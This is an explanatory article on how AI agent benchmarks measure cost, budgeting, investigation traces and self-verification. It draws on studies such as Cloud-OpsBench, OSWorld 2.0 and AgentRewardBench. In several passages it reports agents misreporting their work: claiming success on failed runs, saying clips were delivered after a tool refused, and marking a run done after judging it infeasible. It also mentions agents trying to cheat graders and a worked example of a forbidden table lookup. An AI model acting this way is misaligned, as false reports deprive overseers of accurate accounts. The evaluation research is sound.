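*EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a larger budget changes what an agent decides to do. Each action in its 304 question-answering tasks has a price in invented units, such as 18 for a keyword search, 260 for deep research and 520 for paging a person. In 115 of the tasks, the agent can find the answer only through deep research, and all the steps needed cost about 322 units in total. GPT-5.4 attempted these tasks with budgets of 202, 370 and 644 units, the last two of which were large enough. It used deep research in none of the tasks at the lowest budget, one at the middle and three at the highest.

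As the budget grew, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from using deep research on 1.4% to 19.4% of the 72 tasks where a cheap search would have been enough.

Wu and colleagues conclude that staying within a budget is different from using it to make decisions. GPT-5.4 spent less on average than the other two models tested in the same harness, but passed only 3.9% of all tasks. In most of its runs on tasks that needed deep research, it called no tools, so its problems in this harness went beyond budgeting.

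*CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tests a related skill, choosing the cheapest way to do a job. Agents plan trips with tools that have prices, and some tools combine several steps for slightly more or less than the steps cost separately. On five-step tasks, GPT-4o finished 90.3% but took the cheapest route on only 13.7%. GPT-5 took the cheapest route on 95.5%, but its rate fell below 75% on the hardest tasks and to about 35% when prices changed partway through. Any departure from the cheapest route counts as a miss, however little it adds to the total.

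An agent should also be able to tell when it is unlikely to finish within its budget. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded runs by five models in four environments, then replayed each run turn by turn and asked the same model how much more budget it would need or whether the task had become impossible. In every environment, every model underestimated how much more it would need more often than it overestimated it. On runs that went on to fail, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

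Stopping a run as soon as the model labeled the task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Training can improve budgeting. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained two small models on AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated apps. At every turn, the agent saw its total and remaining allowance of steps, tokens or API calls. For a budget *b*, let $s_i$ be 1 if the agent succeeds at task *i* and 0 otherwise, and let $C_i$ be what it spends. The researchers measured two things over *N* tasks:

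$$\text{success within budget} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\mathbf{1}[C_i \le b], \qquad \text{compliance} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[C_i \le b]$$

An agent that gives up immediately has nearly perfect compliance and no successes, so compliance means little without the other measure.

Before training, the larger model completed 37% of tasks within a stated budget of 36 steps, and the smaller one completed 19%. Training that penalised exceeding the budget generally improved both rates. The trained agents also adapted to the budget, making about 1.9 API calls per step with 10 steps and 1.5 to 1.6 with 32. An agent trained only to succeed made about one call per step at either budget. The improvements carried over to budgets not used in training and to another benchmark.

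The strictest penalty generally produced the best compliance, but its success within budget averaged 6.0 points below the best method at each budget. A milder rule, which gave no reward to runs that exceeded the budget, averaged 3.3 points below.

### Longer investigations on ITBench-AA

ITBench-AA caps runs and reports their cost instead of stating a budget, and its results show that turn counts and cost can be poor guides to a model's accuracy. When the benchmark launched in May 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-5.5 scored 46% with an average of 31 turns per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 30% with 83. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 47%, at $5.38 per task. That was ten points above Gemma 4 31B, at about 38 times its cost of $0.14 per task.

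Longer investigations could lower the score because the benchmark penalises every wrong component on the agent's list. According to Artificial Analysis, models that investigated for longer tended to add symptoms that appeared alongside the fault, or mechanisms further upstream, such as the controller of Chaos Mesh, a tool for causing faults in test systems. An agent that names the controller loses marks even though it has correctly traced the incident back to the test equipment. A real fault, such as a mistyped address in a shop's system, involves no such controller, so this part of the penalty is weak evidence of how an agent would handle real incidents.

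The comparison doesn't prove that extra turns make a model less accurate. A model that doesn't understand an incident may both take more turns and list more suspects. Someone could test this by giving one model the same incidents with several stated turn budgets.

The number of turns is also a poor measure of how long a repair would take. Artificial Analysis estimates time per task by dividing output tokens by the model's output speed. This estimate leaves out time spent waiting for tools. The omission matters little when the agent is searching recorded logs, but restarting a live checkout service could take minutes.

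### What more steps and tokens buy on OSWorld 2.0

Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard reports results for runs capped at 150, 300 and 500 steps. The table shows the share of tasks completed in full. Where the leaderboard gives the cost of a whole run, the table shows that cost divided by the 108 tasks.

| Step cap | GPT-5.5: tasks finished | GPT-5.5: cost per task | Claude Opus 4.7: tasks finished | Claude Opus 4.7: cost per task |
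|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 13.0% | $17.4 | 4.6% | $9.5 |
| 300 | 13.0% | $25.5 | 13.0% | $22.9 |
| 500 | 13.0% | $25.5 | 13.9% | $35.8 |

With a cap of 150 steps, GPT-5.5 looks almost three times as good as Opus 4.7, but the two models are level at 300 steps, and Opus 4.7 is one task ahead at 500. A score at a single cap would not show this change. Raising the cap from 150 to 300 steps increased GPT-5.5's partial score from 46.7% to 49.5%, but the model did not finish any additional tasks.

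The comparison is also uneven because steps can contain different amounts of work. GPT-5.5 could take several actions in one step, while Opus 4.7 took one at a time in these runs. When Opus 4.7 could combine actions too, it finished 18.2% of tasks in an average of 161 steps, down from 318. A step cap therefore favours agents that combine actions, even if they use more tokens or tool calls.

The token and dollar figures in *OSWORLD 2.0* show how expensive the last few points of completion rate are. All three agents below could combine actions and had a 500-step cap. Dividing the cost per task by the completion rate gives the cost per finished task, including the money spent on failures.

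| Agent | Tasks finished | Output tokens per task | Cost per task | Cost per finished task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 37,100 | $25.5 | About $196 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 150,000 | $33.6 | About $185 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 224,000 | $72.4 | About $351 |

Opus 4.7 costs more per attempt than GPT-5.5 but slightly less per finished task. Moving from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 adds $38.8 per attempt and raises the completion rate by 2.4 points, or about $1,600 for each additional finished task. A person needs about 1.6 hours for the median task, so few employers would pay $1,600 to have one more finished. Some of the tokens went toward partial progress, but that rose by only about six points.

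Across the models analysed, recovering from errors and repairing earlier work took up less than 7% of agents' activity. Waiting accounted for 13.9% of all actions.

### What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard found

Costs from different publications are hard to compare because evaluators use different software and count tokens differently. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) presents common software for running agents and logging their costs. The researchers used it for 21,730 runs on nine benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000. The software standardised the evaluations but not the agents' harnesses, which the researchers varied on some benchmarks to see how much the harness mattered.

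For each benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues plotted accuracy against cost and looked for the Pareto frontier, the agents with the highest accuracy at a given cost. The most expensive run was on the frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks, and on average the frontier included fewer than a third of the models. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis, o4-mini and GPT-5 both scored 30%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much.

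A higher reasoning setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons that kept the model, harness and benchmark the same. That is roughly what one would expect if the setting made no difference on average, so it isn't good evidence that extra reasoning lowers accuracy. The higher setting for Anthropic's models allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

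Two agents can also cost very different amounts for nearly the same accuracy. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of live websites, running GPT-5 with the SeeAct harness cost $171, while running Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use cost $1,577, and their accuracy differed by two percentage points. Because both the model and the harness differed, this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the difference in cost. On three other benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues ran the same models with a specialised harness and a general-purpose one. The general-purpose harness was cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons but usually less accurate.

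### When handing over the job saves money

A cheap agent can still be expensive to use if people have to check its work and repair its failures. Let *a* be the cost of running the agent, *v* the cost of checking the result, and *h* the cost of having a person do the job. The agent succeeds with probability *p*. The check misses a share *m* of the failures, and each missed failure causes a loss *L*. If a person redoes the job after every failure that the check catches, the expected cost is

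$$a + v + (1-p)\left[(1-m)h + mL\right]$$

The inputs here are illustrative: *a* = $5, *v* = $15, *h* = $60, *p* = 0.47 and *L* = $1,000. The values of *a* and *p* are close to Opus 4.7's results on ITBench-AA, although that score is an average of partial marks rather than a true success rate.

| Arrangement | Expected cost per job |
|---|---|
| A person does the job | $60.00 |
| Agent, with a check that catches every failure | $51.80 |
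| Agent, with a check that misses 10% of failures | About $101.60 |
| Agent, with no check (*v* = 0, *m* = 1) | $535.00 |

With a perfect check, the agent saves money even though it fails more than half the time. But the saving is only $8.20, and it disappears if the check misses more than about 1.6% of failures. The success rate at which the agent and the person cost the same is

$$p^* = 1 - \frac{h-a-v}{(1-m)h + mL}$$

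This is 33% with a perfect check and 74% with a check that misses a tenth of failures. A benchmark can help estimate *p* and *a*, but the shop has to find out how often its own engineers overlook a bad repair.

By the same calculation, the agent that is cheapest to run may not have the lowest expected cost. With a perfect check, an agent that succeeds 37% of the time and costs $0.14 to run has an expected cost of $52.94. One that succeeds 47% of the time and costs $5.38 to run has an expected cost of $52.18. The more accurate agent costs $5.24 more to run but saves $6 of human work on average. If the person's work cost $30 instead of $60, the agent that is cheaper to run would also have the lower expected cost.

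Early stopping also looks less attractive once human work is included. With these inputs, the token reductions that Lin and colleagues found would save $0.74 to $1.70 per job, while the lost successes would add $0.96 to $2.52 of human work. The stronger reason to stop early is that an engineer can take over sooner. If the broken checkout loses $10 a minute, a failed attempt that delays the engineer by 12 minutes costs another $120, which the formula does not include.

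### Whether cost belongs in the score

Prices can fall quickly, which is a good reason to leave cost out of a benchmark's main score. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 dropped by 80% after its release. A score that included the original price would soon be misleading, even though the agent's abilities hadn't changed. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for one of eight benchmarks when Kapoor and colleagues measured cost in dollars, but for three when they counted tokens. Wu and colleagues used invented units partly because real prices change.

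Users also disagree about how much accuracy is worth. Wu and colleagues calculate a combined score by subtracting a penalty for average cost from the success rate, and the reader can choose the penalty's weight. Claude Sonnet passed 24.0% of their tasks at an average cost of 207 units, while GPT-5.4 passed 3.9% at 97 units. Sonnet ranks higher until the weight reaches about 0.8, when GPT-5.4 overtakes it because of its lower cost.

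A benchmark that ignores cost lets developers raise their scores by spending more, and buyers have to pay today's prices. The usual approach is to report accuracy and cost side by side. For example, the leaderboard's page for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists two results on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research. The model scored 42.2% for $169 with a specialised harness and 33.3% for $127 with a general-purpose one, and neither result is on the accuracy-cost frontier.

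Benchmarks can report scores and costs together only if evaluators supply the costs. None of the 17 highest entries on Snorkel AI's main OSWorld 2.0 table lists a cost. A dollar figure alone can also mislead. Artificial Analysis listed Gemma 4 31B at $0.14 per ITBench-AA task in May and $0.00 in late November, although the hardware to run it still costs money.

If a benchmark publishes the quantities behind the bill, such as tokens and tool calls, readers can apply their own prices. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives every model the same resource limits and reports requests, tool calls, output tokens and time separately from the quality of the work. Its totals include failed runs, which a buyer also pays for, and it compares times only between runs on the same platform. Reporting the spread between runs is also useful, because Rabanser and colleagues found that the same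 agent's costs can vary considerably across repeated attempts at a task.

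## How to judge the trace of a run

Researchers disagree about whether an agent that repairs the checkout by guessing should score lower than one that reads the logs first. Shepard and Salimans grade only the end state so that agents can take different routes. They say this also keeps attention on effects, which are what businesses care about. In AutomationBench, an agent that creates a customer record and updates it five times scores the same as one that updates it once, and the wasted updates show up only in the reported cost.

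*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for diagnosing faults in cloud systems, argues that a correct final answer doesn't show whether the agent found the evidence for it. An agent that guessed may be wrong next time. A check of the final state can also miss harm the agent did during the run.

An evaluator can reasonably ignore the steps an agent took when the grader checks everything that matters and the agent can do no damage along the way, as when it fills in blank cells on a copy of a spreadsheet. The steps matter more when the agent will meet faults that the benchmark doesn't contain, because the buyer is then relying on the agent's method. They also matter whenever the agent has access to something it shouldn't read or change.

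### Scoring the checkout incident step by step

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents for network and IT operations, defines an evidence trace as the sequence of tool calls and their outputs. This definition leaves out the agent's stated reasons, but a reviewer can still check whether the agent found useful evidence early, whether the tool results support its conclusions, whether it had permission for each action, and whether it repeated itself needlessly.

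The survey proposes a score that covers several of these:

$$\text{trace score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(g_i - \lambda c_i - \mu v_i\right)$$

$g_i$ is the information gained at step *i*, $c_i$ is the step's cost, and $v_i$ is 1 if the step breaks a rule and 0 otherwise. The evaluator chooses the weights λ and μ. One suggested measure of the information gained is the reduction in entropy, or uncertainty, about the cause. If all the remaining possible causes are equally likely, halving their number gains one bit.

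Suppose the checkout failure has eight equally likely causes at first. Each tool call costs 1, λ is 0.1 and μ is 2.

| Step | Result | Causes left | Gain | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the checkout log | Connections to the screening service fail | 4 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2. List recent configuration changes | The service's address changed just before the first failure | 2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3. Read the same log again | Nothing new | 2 | 0 | −0.1 |
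| 4. Open the customer table, which is forbidden | Nothing relevant | 2 | 0 | −2.1 |
| 5. Look up the service's real address | It differs from the configured one | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 6. Correct the address | The change is saved | 1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 7. Place a test order | A paid order appears | 1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| **Total** | | | **3** | **0.3** |

Without steps 3 and 4, the agent would have scored 2.5. An end-state check would pass both versions.

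The score can rank an agent that made a forbidden lookup above one that asked for help. An agent that reads one uninformative log and then calls an engineer scores −0.1, which is lower than the score of the agent that opened the customer table. With μ at 0.5, the agent that opened the table would score 1.8. Bilal and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report violations separately, fix the weights before testing and show how the results change with other weights. They propose the score for use within a single benchmark and have not validated it.

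The repair and the test order also only lower the score, because the cause is already known by then. The survey partly makes up for this by pairing the score with outcome measures. The score doesn't reward finding evidence early either, since it would be the same if the agent had opened the customer table last. An evaluator who cares about speed could also count the calls an agent makes before its first useful query.

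Gan and colleagues, who reviewed failures on WebArena-Lite, measured progress differently. They divided each task into *m* subgoals and recorded the share that the evidence confirmed after each step *t*:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} z_{k}(t)$$

where $z_k(t)$ is 1 if subgoal *k* is confirmed and 0 otherwise. If the checkout subgoals are to find the cause, correct the address and get an order through, progress stays at zero for four steps and then rises by a third at each of the last three. It would fall again if the agent undid its repair. This measure credits the repair and the test order, but gives nothing for narrowing eight causes to two.

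Whether a repeated call is redundant depends on whether the system could have changed since the first one. Wang and colleagues count any call that repeats an earlier tool and input as redundant. That is fair in Cloud-OpsBench, where the same query always returns the same answer, and it exposes a real weakness in the small model Qwen3-8B, 45% of whose calls on one of the two test applications were repeats. On a live system, though, an engineer would run the same query before and after a repair to see whether anything had changed, and this rule would count the second query as redundant.

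### Right answers without the evidence

Cloud-OpsBench has 754 incidents covering 57 types of fault. Wang and colleagues put each fault into one of two running applications, OnlineBoutique (a shop with 11 services) or TrainTicket (a booking system with 41). They confirmed that the fault had the intended effect, then recorded what 12 diagnostic tools returned. During a test, the tools replay these recordings, so every agent investigates the same incident but chooses its own queries. In the main experiments, each agent had up to 20 steps to name the faulty component and the type of fault.

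For each incident, annotators listed the facts that an investigation has to establish, three on average, and the tool results that would establish each one. In one example, a service gets no traffic to its programs because it looks for a label that they don't have. The agent must see that the service has no working destinations (*M₁*). It must also see the mismatch, either by reading the label the service requires (*M₂*) and the labels the programs carry (*M₃*), or by reading a configuration file that shows both (*M₄*):

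$$M_1 \wedge \left[M_4 \vee (M_2 \wedge M_3)\right]$$

The evidence closure rate is the share of incidents in which the agent's tool results satisfy the whole formula. If an agent finds *M₁* and *M₂* but never looks at the programs' labels, it gets 0.75 for partial coverage, and the incident doesn't count towards closure. Extra queries don't lower either measure.

On OnlineBoutique, GPT-5 gave the right diagnosis in 68% of incidents but had complete evidence in only 39%. In 33.1% of incidents, its diagnosis was right but its evidence was incomplete. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of repairs to live systems, cites a wider gap for Cloud-OpsBench, with 0.76 accuracy and 0.38 closure.

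The published figures make it possible to work out roughly how often an agent was right with and without complete evidence:

| Model and application | Correct overall | Evidence complete | Correct when complete | Correct when incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OnlineBoutique | 68% | 39% | About 90% | About 54% |
| GPT-5, TrainTicket | 68% | 40% | About 96% | About 49% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, OnlineBoutique | 72% | 64% | About 88% | About 44% |
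| Qwen3-14B, OnlineBoutique | 42% | 55% | About 60% | About 20% |

A diagnosis with complete evidence was much more likely to be right, which supports the worry about guessing. But some of the difference must come from easy incidents, where agents both find the evidence and get the right answer. Qwen3-14B was also wrong in about 40% of the incidents where it had all the evidence it needed, so an agent can collect the evidence and still misinterpret it.

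GPT-5's results on TrainTicket show that guessing can work on faults of medium difficulty but not on hard ones, which leave no explicit clue to the cause. GPT-5 correctly diagnosed 89% of the medium incidents, though it had complete evidence in only 24% of them. It diagnosed none of the hard incidents correctly. Another model, Qwen3-235B, correctly diagnosed only 6% of the hard incidents, though it had complete evidence in 43% of them.

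A more direct test is to make the same model investigate more thoroughly. Wang and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 in five set-ups, with up to 50 diagnostic calls. On TrainTicket, switching from a basic loop of reasoning and tool calls to the Codex harness raised closure from 38% to 81% and accuracy from 55% to 67%, and used about 1.6 times as many tokens. On OnlineBoutique, two other set-ups had complete evidence in 68% and 81% of incidents, but both were 84% accurate, so more evidence can document a diagnosis better without making it more accurate.

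The annotators could have missed valid ways to establish a cause, which would make agents look careless. To check this, the researchers read 100 traces from three models in which the diagnosis was right but the evidence was incomplete. In 73, the agent stopped at a revealing error message without tracing it to its source. In 22, it guessed from evidence that fitted several causes. In the other five, the agent established the cause in a valid way that the annotators had missed.

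Stopping at the error message may be enough for someone who only wants to know which team to call, but it is less useful for a repair. In one TrainTicket incident, an application was using the wrong port to reach its database. The agent found the refused connections, confirmed that the port was unreachable and correctly reported an invalid port, but it never looked up the right one. An agent that did the same in the checkout job could report that the address was wrong, but not what to change it to.

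Every incident in Cloud-OpsBench has a fault, and the agent picks its answer from a list of components and fault types. In practice, the alarm may be false and nobody supplies a list. Fu and colleagues report that ORCA-bench covers this case with 884 incidents and 195 controls in which nothing is wrong. Its agents work from recorded system data, and the benchmark varies how specific the incident report is, when the problem is detected and whether several faults occur together. The weakest model invented an implausible root cause in 40% of its reports. A judge, rather than a fixed answer key, decides whether an agent succeeds.

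Bilal and colleagues suggest a measure that would penalise this kind of invention:

$$\text{stop score} = \Pr(\text{stop} \mid \text{too little evidence}) - \Pr(\text{stop} \mid \text{enough evidence})$$

In their illustration, an evaluator prepares 100 incidents and removes an essential source of evidence from half of them. An agent that stops or calls for help in 42 of the 50 damaged cases and 6 of the 50 intact ones scores 0.84 − 0.12 = 0.72. An agent that does so in every case, or in none, scores zero.

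### How many benchmarks score the route

*AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) rated 15 agent benchmarks on six aspects of behaviour, giving each benchmark 2 if it scores the aspect directly, 1 if its tasks merely involve it, and 0 otherwise. One aspect is control, which is whether the agent chooses correctly among acting, asking, refusing, stopping, confirming and recovering from a mistake. For example, it should ask when a user says "reschedule the meeting" and two meetings match, and confirm before it deletes a billing profile.

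| Aspect | Benchmarks rated 2 |
|---|---|
| Use of tools | 9 |
| Security | 4 |
| Diagnosis of the trace | 3 (AgentRx, ATBench, AgentProcessBench) |
| Control decisions | 2 (τ-bench, ToolSandbox) |
| Memory and state | 1 (ToolSandbox) |
| Efficiency | 0 |

WebArena and OSWorld score 1 on both control and trace diagnosis. Their tasks require many decisions, but the main score doesn't distinguish good decisions from lucky ones. The three benchmarks that test trace diagnosis consist of recorded runs with labelled mistakes, so they measure whether someone can find an error in a trace, not whether an agent avoids making one.

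The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and nobody has independently repeated them. The finding about efficiency also depends on which benchmarks they counted. The paper's text lists OSWorld-Human among the 15, but the table of ratings has different benchmarks in place of it and two others. OSWorld-Human measures efficiency. Under its strict rule, which accounts for how many actions an agent needs, a score of 42.5% drops to 17.4%. The table also omits EcoAgent-Bench and CostBench, which include spending in the score. A safer conclusion is that efficiency is rarely a main score in widely used benchmarks.

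### People, models and rules as judges

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models judge agent traces. Six experts reviewed 1,302 traces from four web agents on five benchmarks. For each trace, they recorded whether the agent had succeeded, whether it had taken unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it had repeated actions without making progress. A second person labelled one agent's WebArena traces and agreed with the original success labels 89.3% of the time.

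The researchers then compared 12 model judges with the experts. Precision is the share of traces a judge marked as successful that the experts also considered successful. Recall is the share of real successes that the judge marked as successful.

| Judge of success | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 81.6% |
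| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3% | 89.8% |

The three models in the table read the final page as text. No model judge in the study had a precision above 70%, so at least three in ten of the runs each one marked as successful had failed. The rules instead missed almost half of the real successes.

Judging side effects was much harder. Lù and colleagues report detailed results for one small judge, GPT-4o mini. In its most precise configuration, it flagged 71% or more of the traces with side effects, but only about 7% of its warnings (about 1 in 14) were correct. Its warnings about repetition were usually correct, but it missed between 41% and 83% of the cases, depending on its input.

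These judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models are probably better at recognising success, but they still disagree on subtler questions. Fu and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to find runs in which an agent had tried to cheat the grader, then compared its judgements with those of other leading models and with some human reviews. Agreement between the judges was poor in some cases.

Judges are also worse at explaining a failure than at recognising one, as were the two models in the study by Dong and colleagues. Mazaheri and Mazaheri asked eight models to identify the mistake in each of 400 short, artificial traces. The models matched the intended label 69% to 95% of the time when they chose from a list of nine categories, but only 54% to 62% of the time when they described the mistake in their own words. A language model wrote both the traces and the labels, and some of the drop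 may come from the software that converted descriptions into categories. Even so, high agreement on a short list of labels is weak evidence that a judge can diagnose a trace unaided.

The same models identified the exact step where the run went wrong in only 9% to 15% of traces, but came within one step in 77% to 94%. The researchers suspect that some models marked the bad action and others marked the result that revealed it. Human reviewers would also need to agree on which of the two to mark before comparing their answers.

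People can label even individual steps fairly consistently. According to Mazaheri and Mazaheri, AgentProcessBench, which has 8,509 labelled steps, reports 89.1% agreement. But few teams have the resources to read every trace. Simple code can find repeated calls and attempts to open a forbidden table, while people read a sample and the runs where a mistake would be serious. A model judge can help choose those runs, but Bilal and colleagues advise against using one as the only measure.

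### Why one reference path is a poor test

Comparing the agent's steps with a record of how an expert did the job is an easier way to automate the judgement, but it would fail a lot of competent work. A Cloud-OpsBench incident has on average three facts to establish and about three ways to establish each. That gives about 27 combinations, without counting different orders or harmless extra queries, and a single expert record matches only one of them.

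Wang and colleagues avoid this by checking which facts the tool results established. They score order only where one fact has to come before another. In the label example, the agent should see that the service has no destinations before investigating the configuration, but it may read the required label and the programs' labels in either order. An agent that finds something too early can still get credit by returning to it later.

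This approach is expensive. After the annotators finished, two auditors with practical experience reviewed every case and a third settled disagreements. Their review changed 9.4% of the annotations. The approach is easier to apply to diagnosis than to most office work, since each incident has a known cause and a finite set of recorded tool results. A team could do it for its ten most common incidents, but probably not for everything an agent might do.

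Bilal and colleagues allow evaluators to measure information gain by comparing the trace with a model answer. Evaluators who do this need to list the acceptable alternatives, or the trace score will have the same fault as a reference path.

### Stated reasons and what drove the action

A trace often includes the agent's explanation of each step, but parts of that explanation may be false, so grading it is no substitute for grading the steps themselves. In AutomationBench, the agent declared success at the end of 72% to 91% of failed runs, depending on the model. Model judges can repeat such errors. In one case that Lù and colleagues describe, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter but wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge accepted this and passed the run. Gan and colleagues therefore told their reviewers to use the agent's notes only as a guide to where evidence might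 be, and Cloud-OpsBench ignores stated reasoning.

An agent's explanation can also describe the system accurately without being the reason for its action. Suppose the agent reads the checkout log, writes that connections to the new address are failing, and restores the old configuration. Everything it wrote is true and supported by the tool results, but it might have restored the old configuration whatever the log contained. A reader could not tell this from the explanation or the evidence closure rate.

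An evaluator can test whether the log guided the agent's decision by changing the evidence. In a second version of the incident, the last configuration change is harmless and the log shows that the payment provider has rejected an expired certificate. If the agent restores the old configuration again, the log did not guide its decision in either run. Recorded incidents suit this kind of test because the evaluator can change one tool result and keep the others the same, provided the altered incident still makes sense.

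## Whether the agent checks its own result

An agent can have good reasons for a repair to the checkout and still be wrong about whether it worked. Verification means the agent uses evidence from the environment to check whether its action had the intended effect.

### Four agents that correct the address

Suppose four agents all find the mistyped address and correct it in the configuration file. Depending on the system, the checkout service either starts using the new address by itself or keeps using the old one until somebody restarts it.

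| Case | What the agent does after the correction | Service reloads by itself | Service needs a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | Closes the ticket | Pass | Fail |
| Check of the wrong thing | Reads the file back, sees the new address and closes the ticket | Pass | Fail |
| Sound check, result ignored | Places a test order, but closes the ticket whatever happens | Pass | Fail |
| Sound check, acted on | Places a test order and, if it fails, restarts the service and tries again | Pass | Pass |

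If the service reloads by itself, the agent that closed the ticket without checking was lucky, but it gets the same score as the agent that confirmed a paid order. If the service needs a restart, three agents fail for different reasons. An agent that never checks may only need an instruction to do so. One that only reads the file back needs a better test, and one that ignores a failed order needs a rule that keeps the ticket open until an order succeeds. Benchmark makers can expose these differences by including incidents in which the obvious repair doesn't take effect.

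End-state grading can also give honest and false reports the same score. *EnvOpt* (2026), a study of environments for training agents, describes two runs in which agents tried to deliver audio clips before they had permission. The tool rejected both attempts. One agent apologised for the error, while the other said it had delivered the clips. Both later got permission, delivered the clips and received the full reward, so training on that reward would not favour the honest report.

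### How often agents check, and what they catch

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured these stages separately for ten agents on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. In each run, language models marked the point where the agent first had a complete solution and classified what the agent concluded from its later checks. In a fresh environment, the researchers then replayed the agent's commands up to that point and ran the official grader on the result.

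| Measure | Average | Range across agents |
|---|---|---|
| Complete first solutions that the agent went on to check | 99.5% | 98.1% to 100% |
| Wrong solutions in which the check exposed an error | 61.4% | 48.9% to 71.5% |
| Exposed errors that the agent then repaired | 49.4% | 23.7% to 75.7% |
| Solutions with a clean check that were in fact correct | 51.5% | |

These agents almost always did some checking, but they missed nearly four in ten wrong solutions. Multiplying the averages suggests that they found and repaired only about 30% of their wrong first solutions. The work they did after the first solution still raised their success rate by an average of 25 percentage points.

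When a check found no error, the solution was correct little more than half the time, partly because the tasks were hard. The averages imply that only about 31% of first solutions were correct. If 80% had been correct and the checks had the same error rates, about 90% of the solutions that passed would have been correct.

The repair rate doesn't show how often agents ignored a bad result, because some tried to fix the error and couldn't. All ten agents used the same harness, and agents in another harness might check less often. Checking seems to be trainable. Luo and colleagues trained three smaller models on examples of a stronger model checking and repairing each model's own solutions, and the smaller models' success rates rose by 10 to 17 points.

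In operations benchmarks, agents sometimes check the wrong thing. *InfraBench* (2026) includes an incident from a university computing centre in which a rebuilt server's new identity did not match the central registry. Some agents saw that the server's status was "approved" and stopped without comparing the underlying keys, so the old record stayed in place.

A check can also be too brief. Fu and colleagues altered a database task so that an outside process restored the fault about once a second. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault, each time after a test write that succeeded before the fault returned. The grader failed all 11. The researchers built this version to test the grader, so the result isn't an estimate of how often such mistakes happen. On the normal version, the agent repaired the fault and correctly reported the repair in all 17 runs.

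*OSWORLD 2.0* reports both inadequate checks and ignored results on longer desktop tasks. Verification took up 9.8% of agents' activity, but they often didn't check the properties the task depended on. On the expense claim, for example, an agent compared the bank charges and read the account-code rules before submitting, but its claim could still have wrong fields or missing documents. In a purchase-order task, agents often didn't revise earlier decisions after messages changed the budget and the permitted suppliers.

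*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour in an agent built on Qwen 3.7-Plus. In one failed OSWorld run, the model wrote, "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible," and then reported it as done. Remarks such as "not working" or "going in circles" appeared in 83% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones. Failed runs were more than twice as long, which accounts for part of the gap.

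### What 310 ITBench traces can and can't explain

In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problems in incident investigations by labelling 310 site reliability engineering traces from ITBench with the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). MAST's 14 labels cover faults in an agent's design (such as losing the conversation history), poor communication (such as failing to ask for clarification) and poor checking. The checking labels include "premature termination" (giving up too soon) and "incorrect verification" (wrongly concluding that the work succeeded).

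| Model | Traces | Average recall | Failure types per failed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100 | 75.5% | 2.6 |
| Kimi-K2 | 105 | 28.6% | 4.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 105 | 12.4% | 5.3 |

Gemini-3-Flash's failures were simpler and typically came from poor checks. Incorrect verification was 52% more common in its failed runs than in its successful ones. It often found the right signals but finished before confirming what they meant. Sebin and colleagues recommend a gate outside the model that lets a run end only after hard evidence, such as a cleared alert.

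The article first calls incorrect verification fatal and says a run that contains it is probably lost, but later lists it among the failures from which agents can recover. Both descriptions can be partly right. A careless check does harm only when the diagnosis is wrong and the check misses the error, so the label can also be common in successful runs.

The 52% difference doesn't show that poor checking caused the failures. Difficult incidents could produce both wrong diagnoses and poor checks, and someone who knows that a diagnosis was wrong may be quicker to call the check inadequate. A better test would give the same model the same incidents with and without the verification gate. The improvements of up to 53% that the article cites for structural changes come from earlier work on memory and stopping rules, not from a verification gate.

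The traces also support the earlier point that repeating a query isn't always wasteful. More than 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs contained repeated steps, and Gemini-3-Flash repeated itself less in its failed runs. Sebin and colleagues suggest that it sometimes failed because it hadn't looked again.

### How often agents claim success after failing

A false claim of completion is more dangerous than an admitted failure because nobody knows they need to take over. Agents falsely claimed completion in most of their failed runs on AutomationBench. Several other studies have compared agents' claims with a record of what happened.

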